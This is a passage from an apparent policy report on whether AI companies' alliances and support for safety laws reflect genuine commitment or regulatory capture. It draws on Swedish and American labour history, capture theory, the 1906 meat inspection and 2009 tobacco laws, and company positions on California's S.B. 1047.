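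Until the early 1930s Sweden lost more working days to strikes and lockouts, relative to its labour force, than any other country. The Social Democrats formed a government in 1932 and came to seem likely to stay in power for a long time. Korpi argues that this prospect led employers to compromise. Only Sweden, Norway and Austria went from very high levels of industrial conflict before the Second World War to low levels after it, and they were also the only countries where social democrats established a lasting hold on government. Three countries are a small sample, and Norway's employers were also highly organised, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of labour's power from that of employers' ability to act together.

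The archives are more damaging to Swenson's claim that employers were content with Social Democratic rule. From 1933 the heads of Sweden's five largest multinationals met in a private group, the Directors' Club, which tried to remove the government. In 1942 a wider circle of business leaders began raising money for the Conservative and Liberal parties and secretly passed them some of SAF's conflict funds. Sigfrid Edström, SAF's chairman, whom Swenson presents as a consensus builder, belonged to both groups.

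Swenson and Korpi also disagree about the 1946 pension reform. Swenson notes that employers opposed a cheaper, income-tested version and concludes that they were sometimes more generous than the Social Democrats. Korpi replies that the Conservatives' share of the vote had almost halved between 1930 and 1944, and that by 1946 every party accepted much higher pensions. An income test would have excluded many Conservative voters, so opposing it at that stage was easy.

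Korpi explains better than Swenson why Sweden legislated when it did. But his evidence doesn't show that employers would have preferred no public insurance. A company can value a law and still fund efforts to defeat the party that passed it, perhaps because of taxes. Employers' late support doesn't prove they were reluctant, either. Swenson could also draw on confidential minutes from SAF, the Swedish employers' confederation.

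Swedish employers were much less accommodating about ownership. In 1976 LO proposed union-controlled funds that would buy shares in private companies. Even after the government had greatly weakened the plan, employers' organisations held huge street demonstrations against it between 1983 and 1985. A public wealth fund holding AI companies' shares would be more like these funds than like sickness insurance, so the Swedish precedent for employer support probably doesn't extend to it.

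### How American unions won private pensions

A union's political strategy can affect what kind of benefit its members get. *Political Mediation and American Old-Age Security Exceptionalism* (McCarthy, 2014) examines 7,401 documents from unions and business associations to explain why private pensions grew quickly in the United States after the Second World War while Social Security did not. Private plans covered 3.8 million workers in 1940 and 21.6 million in 1960. Until 1970, increases in public benefits only made up for inflation.

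The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions with more than five million members, wanted both kinds of pension. In 1943 it set up a political action committee to get out the vote for Democrats. But Republicans and Southern Democrats could block a larger Social Security programme in Congress, and many Northern Democrats didn't try very hard to pass one. President Harry Truman had more control over the federal agencies that handled labour disputes, and he could use them to reward the unions for their support.

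The CIO needed this help because returning soldiers had filled the labour market and companies could sit out a strike. In April 1948 the National Labor Relations Board, whose members the president appoints, ruled that the Inland Steel Company had to bargain over pensions. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand a year later. When steelworkers prepared to strike in 1949, Truman appointed a board, which recommended that employers pay for pensions and insurance. Unions and employers improved benefits of this kind in 47% of the 399 contracts they renewed that year before Truman's board reported, and in 96% of the 88 they renewed afterwards.

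To check that Truman was repaying votes and not favouring unions in general, McCarthy compares the CIO with farm workers in California. They belonged to the American Federation of Labor, which hadn't endorsed him. During their strike at the DiGiorgio Fruit Company, Truman extended and enlarged a programme that brought in Mexican contract workers, which badly weakened the union.

The comparison is suggestive, but federal labour law excluded farm workers, so the board couldn't have ordered their employers to bargain. Truman had also seized the coal mines in 1946 and helped the mineworkers win a pioneering pension plan, although their union had left the CIO four years earlier. In that case, fear of a coal shortage may have mattered more than votes.

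The alliance McCarthy describes was between unions and politicians, against employers. The National Association of Manufacturers gave way only when it accepted that compulsory bargaining over pensions was "now a fact". Still, the case shows that alliances tend to produce the benefits their members can deliver. The CIO's allies could deliver contracts, which left out workers whose employers offered no plan.

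### Building unions and data centres

AI companies could form alliances with several groups, which want different things and have different ways of putting pressure on them.

| Possible partner | What it may want | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Building unions | Union jobs and apprenticeships | Skilled labour for data centres |
| Other unions | Limits on layoffs and monitoring, and a share of the gains | Cooperation with AI at work, and votes |
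| Safety campaigners | Testing, audits and incident reports | Endorsements, and an end to campaigns for stricter laws |
| Insurers | Records and standards that help them price risk | Affordable cover |
| Business customers | Reliable models and clear liability | Orders |
| Communities near data centres | Protection from noise and higher bills, and money for local services | Planning permission |

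Insurers and business customers could be useful allies for a careful developer, because they would also benefit from knowing which models had passed an independent test. The largest joint effort so far is between OpenAI and the building unions. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the unions' umbrella body, to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI needs the workers because, by its own estimate, its plans for 2030 require about 20% more skilled tradespeople than currently exist, as GBCA, a contractors' association, reports. OpenAI promised $1.5 million for training and recruitment.

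The following month the unions won a labour agreement for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Saline Township, Michigan. The unions expect the project to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices (NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026). Microsoft and NABTU are offering free AI courses to construction workers (Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026), and Meta signed an agreement to bring apprentices from union training centres to its building sites (the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*).

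The companies got political help in return. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, Levy (2026) reports that unions opposed a statewide moratorium on data centres in Maine, a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy, and an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres. Maine's bill was later vetoed, though the veto alone doesn't show how much the unions' lobbying mattered. Katie Muth, a Pennsylvania state senator, told Levy that her bill to regulate data centres had struggled to win support from fellow Democrats because it was competing with a union-backed bill she considered weaker.

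This fits the definition of a cross-class alliance well. Both sides want the construction and face the same opponents among residents and legislators. Some union members depend heavily on this work. An official in central Ohio estimated that data centres provide at least 40% of building union members' working hours there. But on these bills the alliance worked against binding regulation, and in Virginia it defended a tax break. A company's alliance with a union is therefore poor evidence that the company supports either regulation or redistribution.

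Residents can also bargain with companies. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building unions, advised communities to ask for changes to a project or millions of dollars for schools instead of simply refusing it. OpenAI says that communities that help build AI infrastructure should share in the opportunities it creates. Towns can get real benefits this way, but only where companies want to build.

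### Other unions and campaigners

Unions whose members may lose work to AI have mostly organised separately from the companies. In March 2026 OpenAI and Google helped fund an AI event in Washington. Two days later the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, held its own, where labour leaders discussed how to fight the threat to jobs (Bloomberg Government, *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand*, 2026). The building unions belong to the AFL-CIO, so the federation includes both allies of the industry and some of its strongest critics.

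Unions and safety campaigners have started to work together. The AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a group of 40 organisations that asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute later added its name, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AFL-CIO also campaigns for strong state laws on AI safety. An AI company seeking allies for a demanding law could approach these groups, though it would probably have to accept rules on dismissing and monitoring workers as well as on catastrophic risk.

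OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, became partners on a ballot measure on children's AI safety after opposing each other over legislation. In 2025 Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill to restrict chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). Common Sense Media blamed the technology companies in a statement titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

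Both then prepared ballot measures for California's voters. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while its rival's added bans on what AI systems children could use, and each provided that the measure with more votes would prevail (CalMatters, 2026). On 9 January 2026 they merged the two measures. The merged measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, prevent chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, and give parents more control, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

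OpenAI had accepted duties that its own measure lacked. But its earlier opposition and the timing suggest a bargain between opponents, since it settled only when a stricter measure might have reached the ballot. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI feared a ban like Australia's on social media for children under 16, LAist reported. Another critic objected that requiring two-thirds of the legislature to approve later changes could block stronger rules, though this would also have made it harder for OpenAI to weaken the law. The measure still needed signatures at the time, so the partners had agreed on a text, but it was not yet law.

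### When an alliance can hold

Employers are more likely to form an alliance when they need something that only their partner can supply. Swedish employers needed scarce labour and an end to costly strikes, and AI companies similarly need electricians and pipefitters. These companies depend much less on the call-centre workers or drivers whom their products might replace. A developer may value the credibility that safety campaigners can supply, but it can operate without their approval.

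An alliance also benefits if an association can bind its members. Without SAF's fines and funds, a Swedish company could have promised restraint and then poached another company's workers. No association of AI companies has comparable power, and the companies disagree about what they want. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)), while OpenAI's president helped fund the opposing side. US antitrust law generally lets employers bargain jointly with a union over pay, but this exemption wouldn't cover an agreement to delay new models. A partner that wants the whole industry to change its behaviour therefore needs a statute.

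Both sides must also gain something that a third party would resist. Careful developers and safety campaigners could both gain from a law that raised costs for careless developers. A higher tax on profits could unite unions with OpenAI and Anthropic against their profitable rivals, but the alliance might end once the two developers made a profit themselves. It is harder to see which rivals a tax on tokens or shares would hurt enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to want it.

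Finally, the partner needs a way to punish a company that breaks its word. Building unions could withhold workers from the next project, and delaying a multibillion-dollar data centre is expensive. Common Sense Media could threaten OpenAI with a rival ballot measure. A campaign group that has only endorsed a company can withdraw its endorsement, but by then the company may already have the law it wanted.

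### Companies that sell substitutes for labour

There is a reasonable case that an AI developer should bargain with the workers its products may replace, even though it seems to have little reason to share its gains with them. The developer may hope to earn money by helping its customers employ fewer people.

Developers sell to employers whose staff have to make the product work. Workers know exceptions and shortcuts in their jobs that aren't in any manual, and they can be slow to share them. Unions can also negotiate restrictions on AI, and they are prioritizing contract terms that prevent mass layoffs and overly broad use of the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Anne Lofaso, a law professor quoted there, says that concessions in contracts tend to create pressure to extend the same rights to other workers.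 If enough contracts and laws limited AI, developers could lose more in sales than they would spend supporting generous help for displaced workers.

Unions and companies have made such an exchange before. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast agreed to let shipping companies bring in labour-saving machinery, accepting that there would be fewer jobs in future. In return, the companies promised about $29 million over five and a half years to protect dockworkers' earnings and pay for early retirement. The agreement allowed the companies to introduce the machines without a long fight on the docks.

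But the companies that paid the dockworkers were their employers, and the manufacturers of the machinery were not part of the deal. AI developers are in the manufacturers' position. They don't employ most of the people their products replace, and if one unionised customer refuses to buy, they can sell to its competitors. Swedish employers shared the cost of benefits when labour was scarce, but a good substitute for labour would end the scarcity and remove that reason to share the cost. The employers in Mares's account also needed to protect workers' investment in their skills, but a developer doesn't need to do so if its customers no longer need those skills.

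Some disputes also leave little room for compromise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters have fought the arrival of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi service, in Massachusetts, and that one of their local branches supports a bill that would require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. With an operator in every car, Waymo would lose most of the wage savings that make driverless taxis attractive.

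Even a good bargain between a company and a union may not last if automation weakens the union. Suppose a company promises a union 10 a year, and a strike would cost the company 50. Paying is cheaper than facing a strike. If automation later reduces the cost of a strike to 5, the company would save money by breaking its promise, and the union would have fewer members left to object.

The case for bargaining is therefore strongest for companies that use AI in unionised workplaces, and much weaker for the developers that supply them. Displaced workers can still vote, so a developer may support redistribution because it fears how they will vote, but that is accommodation. Workers who want protection that outlasts their bargaining power have good reason to seek it in law, with secure funding, while employers still need them. Benefits tied to a job, like the pensions the CIO won, would be a poor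 substitute once that job disappears.

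## Rules that protect established companies

A company can genuinely support a law because it expects the law to hold back its competitors, even if everyone else ends up worse off. Economists and political scientists call this danger regulatory capture.

### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler began with the state's unique power to force people to pay or obey. An industry that can direct this power can raise its profits in ways that no company could alone. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Later writers attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to his article, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it.

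Stigler listed four things an industry may seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over who enters the market, measures against substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and enforced prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. In his example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. The oil industry would have found a subsidy half that size as attractive, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

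To test the theory, he looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted loose ones. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

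Stigler didn't think the largest companies always got what they wanted. Small companies have more weight in politics than in the market, and the oil quotas favoured them. The smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

Stigler's theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins. ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and politics, notes that industries oppose new rules too often for the theory to explain most new rules. Stigler also thought that people should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. But almost every law leaves some companies better off than others, so someone looking for a company that benefited will almost always find one, whatever the law's purpose was.

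### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why moral campaigners and profit-seekers often back the same law. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors are closed for the day. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed costly new rules in an earlier government job and was surprised to find that some of the affected industries feared he would succeed in removing the rules.

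The Baptists and the bootleggers don't need to meet or bargain, whereas partners in a cross-class alliance usually do. The two groups disagree about enforcement, since the Baptists also want the police to arrest the bootleggers. A legislator can therefore learn from the provisions that only one group wants. For example, a safety campaigner and a large AI developer might both support outside audits but disagree about whether a bad audit should stop a release.

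In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". It explains how a law can attract such different supporters, but it doesn't show whether the law is good. Sunday closing laws may reduce drinking even if they also enrich bootleggers.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

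- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough for others to show that it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a company had a motive to capture a regulator, or benefited from its decisions, doesn't prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Moss and Carpenter give another example in *Conclusion*. In 1927 federal regulators refused to widen the band of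 radio frequencies for broadcasting, and later writers blamed the established stations. A closer study found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

This standard is hard to meet. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, notes that Carpenter and Moss admit there may be no case that meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but find even that case hard to prove. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. This works when an agency departs from its statute, but not when the question is whether companies shaped the statute itself in their favor, which is the usual charge in AI.

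Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a rule would give the public a net benefit of 60. If industry influence reduces that by 30, the public still gains 30, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. If it reduces the benefit by 70, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule, which they would call strong capture. Abolishing a captured rule, as Stigler's followers often recommended, makes sense only when capture is strong, whereas weak capture is a reason to repair the rule.

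### The meatpackers and the law of 1906

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, and in his *Special Message* to Congress on 4 June (The American Presidency Project, 1906) he called the conditions they found "revolting". Under the existing law, companies could sell uninspected meat across state lines, and the government could not make them keep their plants clean.

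Roosevelt supported a bill by Senator Albert Beveridge that would have charged packers a fee of no more than 8 cents for each animal they slaughtered. Roosevelt said he would have preferred the government to pay, but he feared that Congress could defeat the law by giving the inspectors too little money once the public lost interest.

The large packers fought the inspection fee. According to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024), Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that the packers had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". Wilson also wanted Congress to extend inspection to smaller companies, which didn't have to destroy diseased animals and so had "a tremendous advantage". The packers worked with two allies on the committee to rewrite the bill. By mid-June the committee had agreed to spend $2 million of public money on inspection,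 according to the Evening Post's *Inspection of Meat* (1906), and it did not require labels to state when the meat was canned. The final law also used public money to pay for inspection.

Livestock producers also wanted public funding, but effective inspection mattered more to them than avoiding the fee. The Oregonian (1906) reported that one of their spokesmen preferred the government to pay, but said "we will pay any cost" if government funding caused trouble. Cattle prices had fallen, and he thought no bill would calm the public unless it satisfied the president.

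The industry's action is easy to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest is also fairly clear, since people wanted safe meat and enough funding for inspectors to check it. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, found that tuberculosis in cattle was then a serious and growing danger to human health, and that genuine health concerns led to regulation.

It is harder to show that the packers moved the law away from the public interest. They avoided a small fee and exposed the inspectors to the risk Roosevelt had described, but Congress reduced that risk by making the funding permanent, at $3 million a year. Requiring smaller companies to sell inspected meat helped the large packers, but it also protected the people who ate the smaller companies' meat.

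Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, thinks the law served the large packers at the public's expense. He reports that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and that the industry blamed the law for raising the price of meat by three to five cents a pound. Separate machinery and cleaner buildings cost small plants proportionally more, and the Department of Agriculture sometimes refused to send inspectors to companies it thought too small, which ended their interstate trade. These costs were real, but some of the companies that left the interstate market may have been selling meat unfit to eat, and Newman concedes that federal regulation improved meat quality. The funding clause looks like weak capture, and Newman's evidence doesn't establish strong capture.

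Newman also disagrees with the historian Gabriel Kolko, who thought the packers had welcomed regulation as a way to burden small competitors. In Newman's account, they were mostly defending themselves against other groups' proposals. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) links an earlier inspection law, passed in 1891, partly to rival local slaughterhouses and to farmers who feared the big Chicago companies. The packers' support in 1906 was mixed. They had wanted inspection at public expense since about 1889, when European countries were refusing American pork, but they accepted the new sanitary rules only after the scandal.

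### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and had about half of the American market, supported the law. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

The rivals had a good argument. The law restricted advertising, which a smaller brand needs more than a brand every smoker already knows. It also required new cigarettes to pass an FDA review unless they were substantially equivalent to products already on sale. Two months after the law passed, Reynolds and Lorillard sued to overturn many of the marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris did not join.

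A company can gain from a law like this even if the law reduces smoking. In an invented example, smokers buy 100 packs before the law and 90 after it, and the leading company's share rises from 50% to 56% because its rivals can no longer advertise freely. The leader's sales rise from 50 packs to 50.4, while everyone else's fall from 50 to 39.6. The same provision can therefore benefit both the leader and the public.

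Philip Morris lobbied for the law, but so did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading health group. Whether the company moved policy away from the public interest depends on what the law is compared with. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, so the law was much stricter than what came before, though milder than some health advocates wanted. It banned flavourings other than menthol, which it left to the FDA, and it barred the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. If Philip Morris obtained those limits, this was at most weak capture, because the public still got a regulator it had lacked.

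The timing suggests that Philip Morris preferred the law to no law. It began to support legislation just after the FDA lost its power to regulate tobacco, in a court case the company had helped to win. But the company faced other dangers, including a federal racketeering suit, and in internal documents it connected its support for regulation with an effort to repair its reputation and its position in court. It was also not a dependable ally of the FDA after supporting the law. In 2015 it joined its rivals in suing the agency over a policy that would have required review of some changes to labels.

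### Seventeen interviews about AI

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They gave the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
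| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling legislators that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and hired lobbyists |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying computing power that universities can't afford |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |

The media and the status of technology executives, whom politicians like to be near, also each came up in seven interviews. Donations came up as important at the time in only four. The interviews took place before the large political committees described earlier began spending on AI, so new interviews might well produce a different order.

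Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said developers had not yet made enough money to think about protecting their markets. Another said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The third, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

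The counts show what these experts thought was important, not how often companies used each channel or whether it changed a law. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly through personal referrals and interviewed nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models. The table may also have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against making that charge while the rules are still under debate. They also question the sincerity of some accusers, since a company can call a rule "capture" because it doesn't want to obey it.

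### The argument that AI safety rules are capture

Venture investors and supporters of open models have often argued that large developers promote safety rules to protect themselves. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Large developers asked for the rules.
2. Complying with them costs small developers proportionally more.
3. The extra cost keeps competitors out or drives them away.
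4. The public loses more from weaker competition than it gains in safety.
5. The developers sought this result, and their lobbying helped to bring it about.

Large developers asked for rules in 2023, when Altman proposed a licensing agency, but they haven't consistently supported the bills that followed. According to Amodei, every large company intensely disliked S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill. If strict safety rules reliably shut out competitors, at least some of the companies that stood to benefit should have welcomed the bill.

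The claim about costs is usually true when a law has no exemptions. Suppose every developer, whatever its size, has to spend $10 million a year on safety staff, audits and reports to comply. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical companies, first under a law that covers everyone and then under one that covers only companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the revenue threshold |
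|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
| $500 million | 2% of revenue | 2% of revenue |
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |

Without a threshold, the smallest company pays 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. With a threshold, the smallest company pays nothing, and a company just above the threshold pays the largest share. If that company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $50 million in revenue to recover the $10 million. It might therefore delay some growth to stay below the threshold.

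California and New York combine this revenue threshold with their compute threshold, so a software company with $2 billion in revenue and only small models has no duties under these laws. A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold avoids most of the duties until its revenue passes the revenue threshold. This makes it difficult to argue that these laws keep small companies out.

Future entrants have more reason to worry, because a start-up's investors care about what it will pay once it succeeds. The compute threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run at 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million now and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years, the same run would cost $50 million, and a $10 million compliance cost would have risen from 5% of the run's price to 20%. The revenue threshold would still protect most newcomers,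 but legislators could lower it later.

Most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are below the thresholds, and the large ones can afford to write a safety plan. But no developer can monitor or switch off copies that other people run on their own computers. A law that required this would in effect forbid publishing the weights of any covered model, however rich the developer was. It would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, along with their investors, and hurt start-ups that build products on free models, even though the start-ups would owe no compliance costs themselves.

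A power to block releases would also affect large companies unequally. Suppose a new model brings in 60% of annual revenue at a company that sells only AI, and 6% at one that also sells advertising and cloud computing. A month's delay would cost the first company 5% of its annual revenue and the second 0.5%. On this calculation, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose a larger share of their revenue than Google or Microsoft, so their support for such a power would be hard to explain as an attempt to burden those rivals.

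People disagree most about whether the public would lose more than it gained. Someone who thinks advanced models could cause a catastrophe will accept less competition to prevent it, but someone who thinks the danger is invented will not. Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation and competitiveness. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic who alleges capture should at least say how much safety the rules provide and why that safety doesn't justify what the public loses. In most versions of the argument, critics simply assume that the public loses more than it gains.

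There is little direct evidence of companies' intent. The former staffer's suspicion is plausible, since a company that already tests its models would like its rivals to pay for testing too. But a company might also want this because of the race described earlier, in which each developer would test if the others had to. It might be possible to tell the two motives apart from internal documents, as it partly was for Philip Morris.

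The charge is therefore weak against the state transparency laws and stronger against licensing. A licensing agency can turn applicants away, and it may come to depend on established companies to tell it what a safe model looks like. The Civil Aeronautics Board shows that such an agency can keep a market closed for a long time.

### Amodei's answer and his critics

In December 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record on regulation in a long post on X. According to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report that includes a translation of the post, he read economic theory in 2024 to check whether the charge of regulatory capture was sound. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI regulation makes basically no sense.

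He gave this answer briefly, without a detailed argument. The exemptions for small companies support him, and so does the hostility of large companies to S.B. 1047. But he is an interested party, and he admitted in the same post that Anthropic is not free of bias. The critics can also reply that established companies could still shape a law whose burden is low today, because they have the staff to attend consultations and propose definitions, while companies that don't exist yet have nobody to object on their behalf.

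Amodei also defended a position that he said might look self-serving. He thinks an agency that can block any model at will may become lax, while one that must justify each decision, for instance in court, may be more rigorous. This could be right, since an agency may prepare its reasons more carefully if it expects a judge to read them. But a court process would also give developers a chance to delay or defeat a decision, and outsiders can't easily tell whether such advice reflects a company's experience or its interests.

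### Capture by weakening a law

Companies can also capture regulation by making rules less strict than the public interest or the original statute requires, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this is now probably more common than using regulation to keep out competitors. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to national banks.

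The two kinds of capture can call for opposite remedies. A high threshold protects small developers from fixed costs, but it also leaves more models outside the law. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. An amendment that a company presents as help for start-ups may therefore mainly benefit that company, and legislators should check which companies it would exempt.

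The dispute over facial recognition shows how companies' public support for regulation can help weaken it. In 2019 campaigners were calling for bans on the technology in policing and other sensitive areas, and San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using it. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, recall that several technology companies then stopped resisting regulation and began to say they supported it. In practice, they argue, the companies backed mild measures that would undercut stronger ones. Washington State passed a law in 2020 with Microsoft's support. Brennan and colleagues describe its contents as optional audits and public consultation.

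That description leaves out some of the law's stricter parts. The law generally required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition for continuous surveillance, and it made agencies publish reports on how they used the technology. It restricted the police more than having no state law would have, but it was much weaker than a ban, so the case for corrosive capture depends on whether Washington would otherwise have passed a ban. If a ban had a 10% chance of passing, Microsoft's support probably helped the public get a modest law, but if the chance was 60%, the company may have helped prevent a much stronger one. Brennan and colleagues don't show which is closer to the truth.

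Critics fear that AI companies will repeat the tactic with a federal disclosure law that limits how strict state rules can be. They had in mind Dario Amodei's 2025 call for a transparency standard. Amodei has since conceded that the preemption wording in Anthropic's leaked draft bill was too broad. Washington State's facial recognition law set no such limit on local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, went further than the state by banning its own agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using the technology.

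## Company positions on state and European safety laws

A company's claim to support regulation is easiest to check against a particular bill, because legislators keep each version of the bill and companies write letters about them. The five best-known state proposals differ most in who may check a developer's safety claims.

| Bill | Outside checks | Limit on releasing a model | Status in early December 2026 |
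|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 1047 (2024) | Annual audit | No release if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California, S.B. 53 (2025) | None | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | None | None in the final version | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 (2026) | Annual audit | None | Enacted |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Annual audit, and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days | None | The two chambers are still negotiating |

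### California's S.B. 1047

McKay reported in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* that S.B. 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. They would also have needed annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

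Most large developers opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, ThePrint reported in August 2024. Google and Meta wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, was the exception, saying that California should probably pass it. In its letter to Governor Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted an "important and appropriate role" for AI regulation but called the bill's requirements premature and asked for a veto. Business witnesses responded similarly to Social Security in 1935.

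Anthropic took a position between these. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from suing over most violations before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. In mid-August legislators dropped the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue, and lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care".

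In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. The letter shows that Anthropic wanted a milder bill than the one the legislature was about to pass, but thought this one was probably better than none. If Newsom vetoed it, California was unlikely to pass anything stricter soon, so Anthropic had little reason to feign support. Its support was too qualified to help Newsom much if he wanted to sign.

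Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

### Amodei and the critics on the amendments

In his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 translated, Dario Amodei explained why he had sought amendments. He believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and Anthropic wasn't yet large enough to count as one. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternative versions of the bill and trying to soften other companies' opposition. He thinks he nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He then called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. By his account, one investor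 had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

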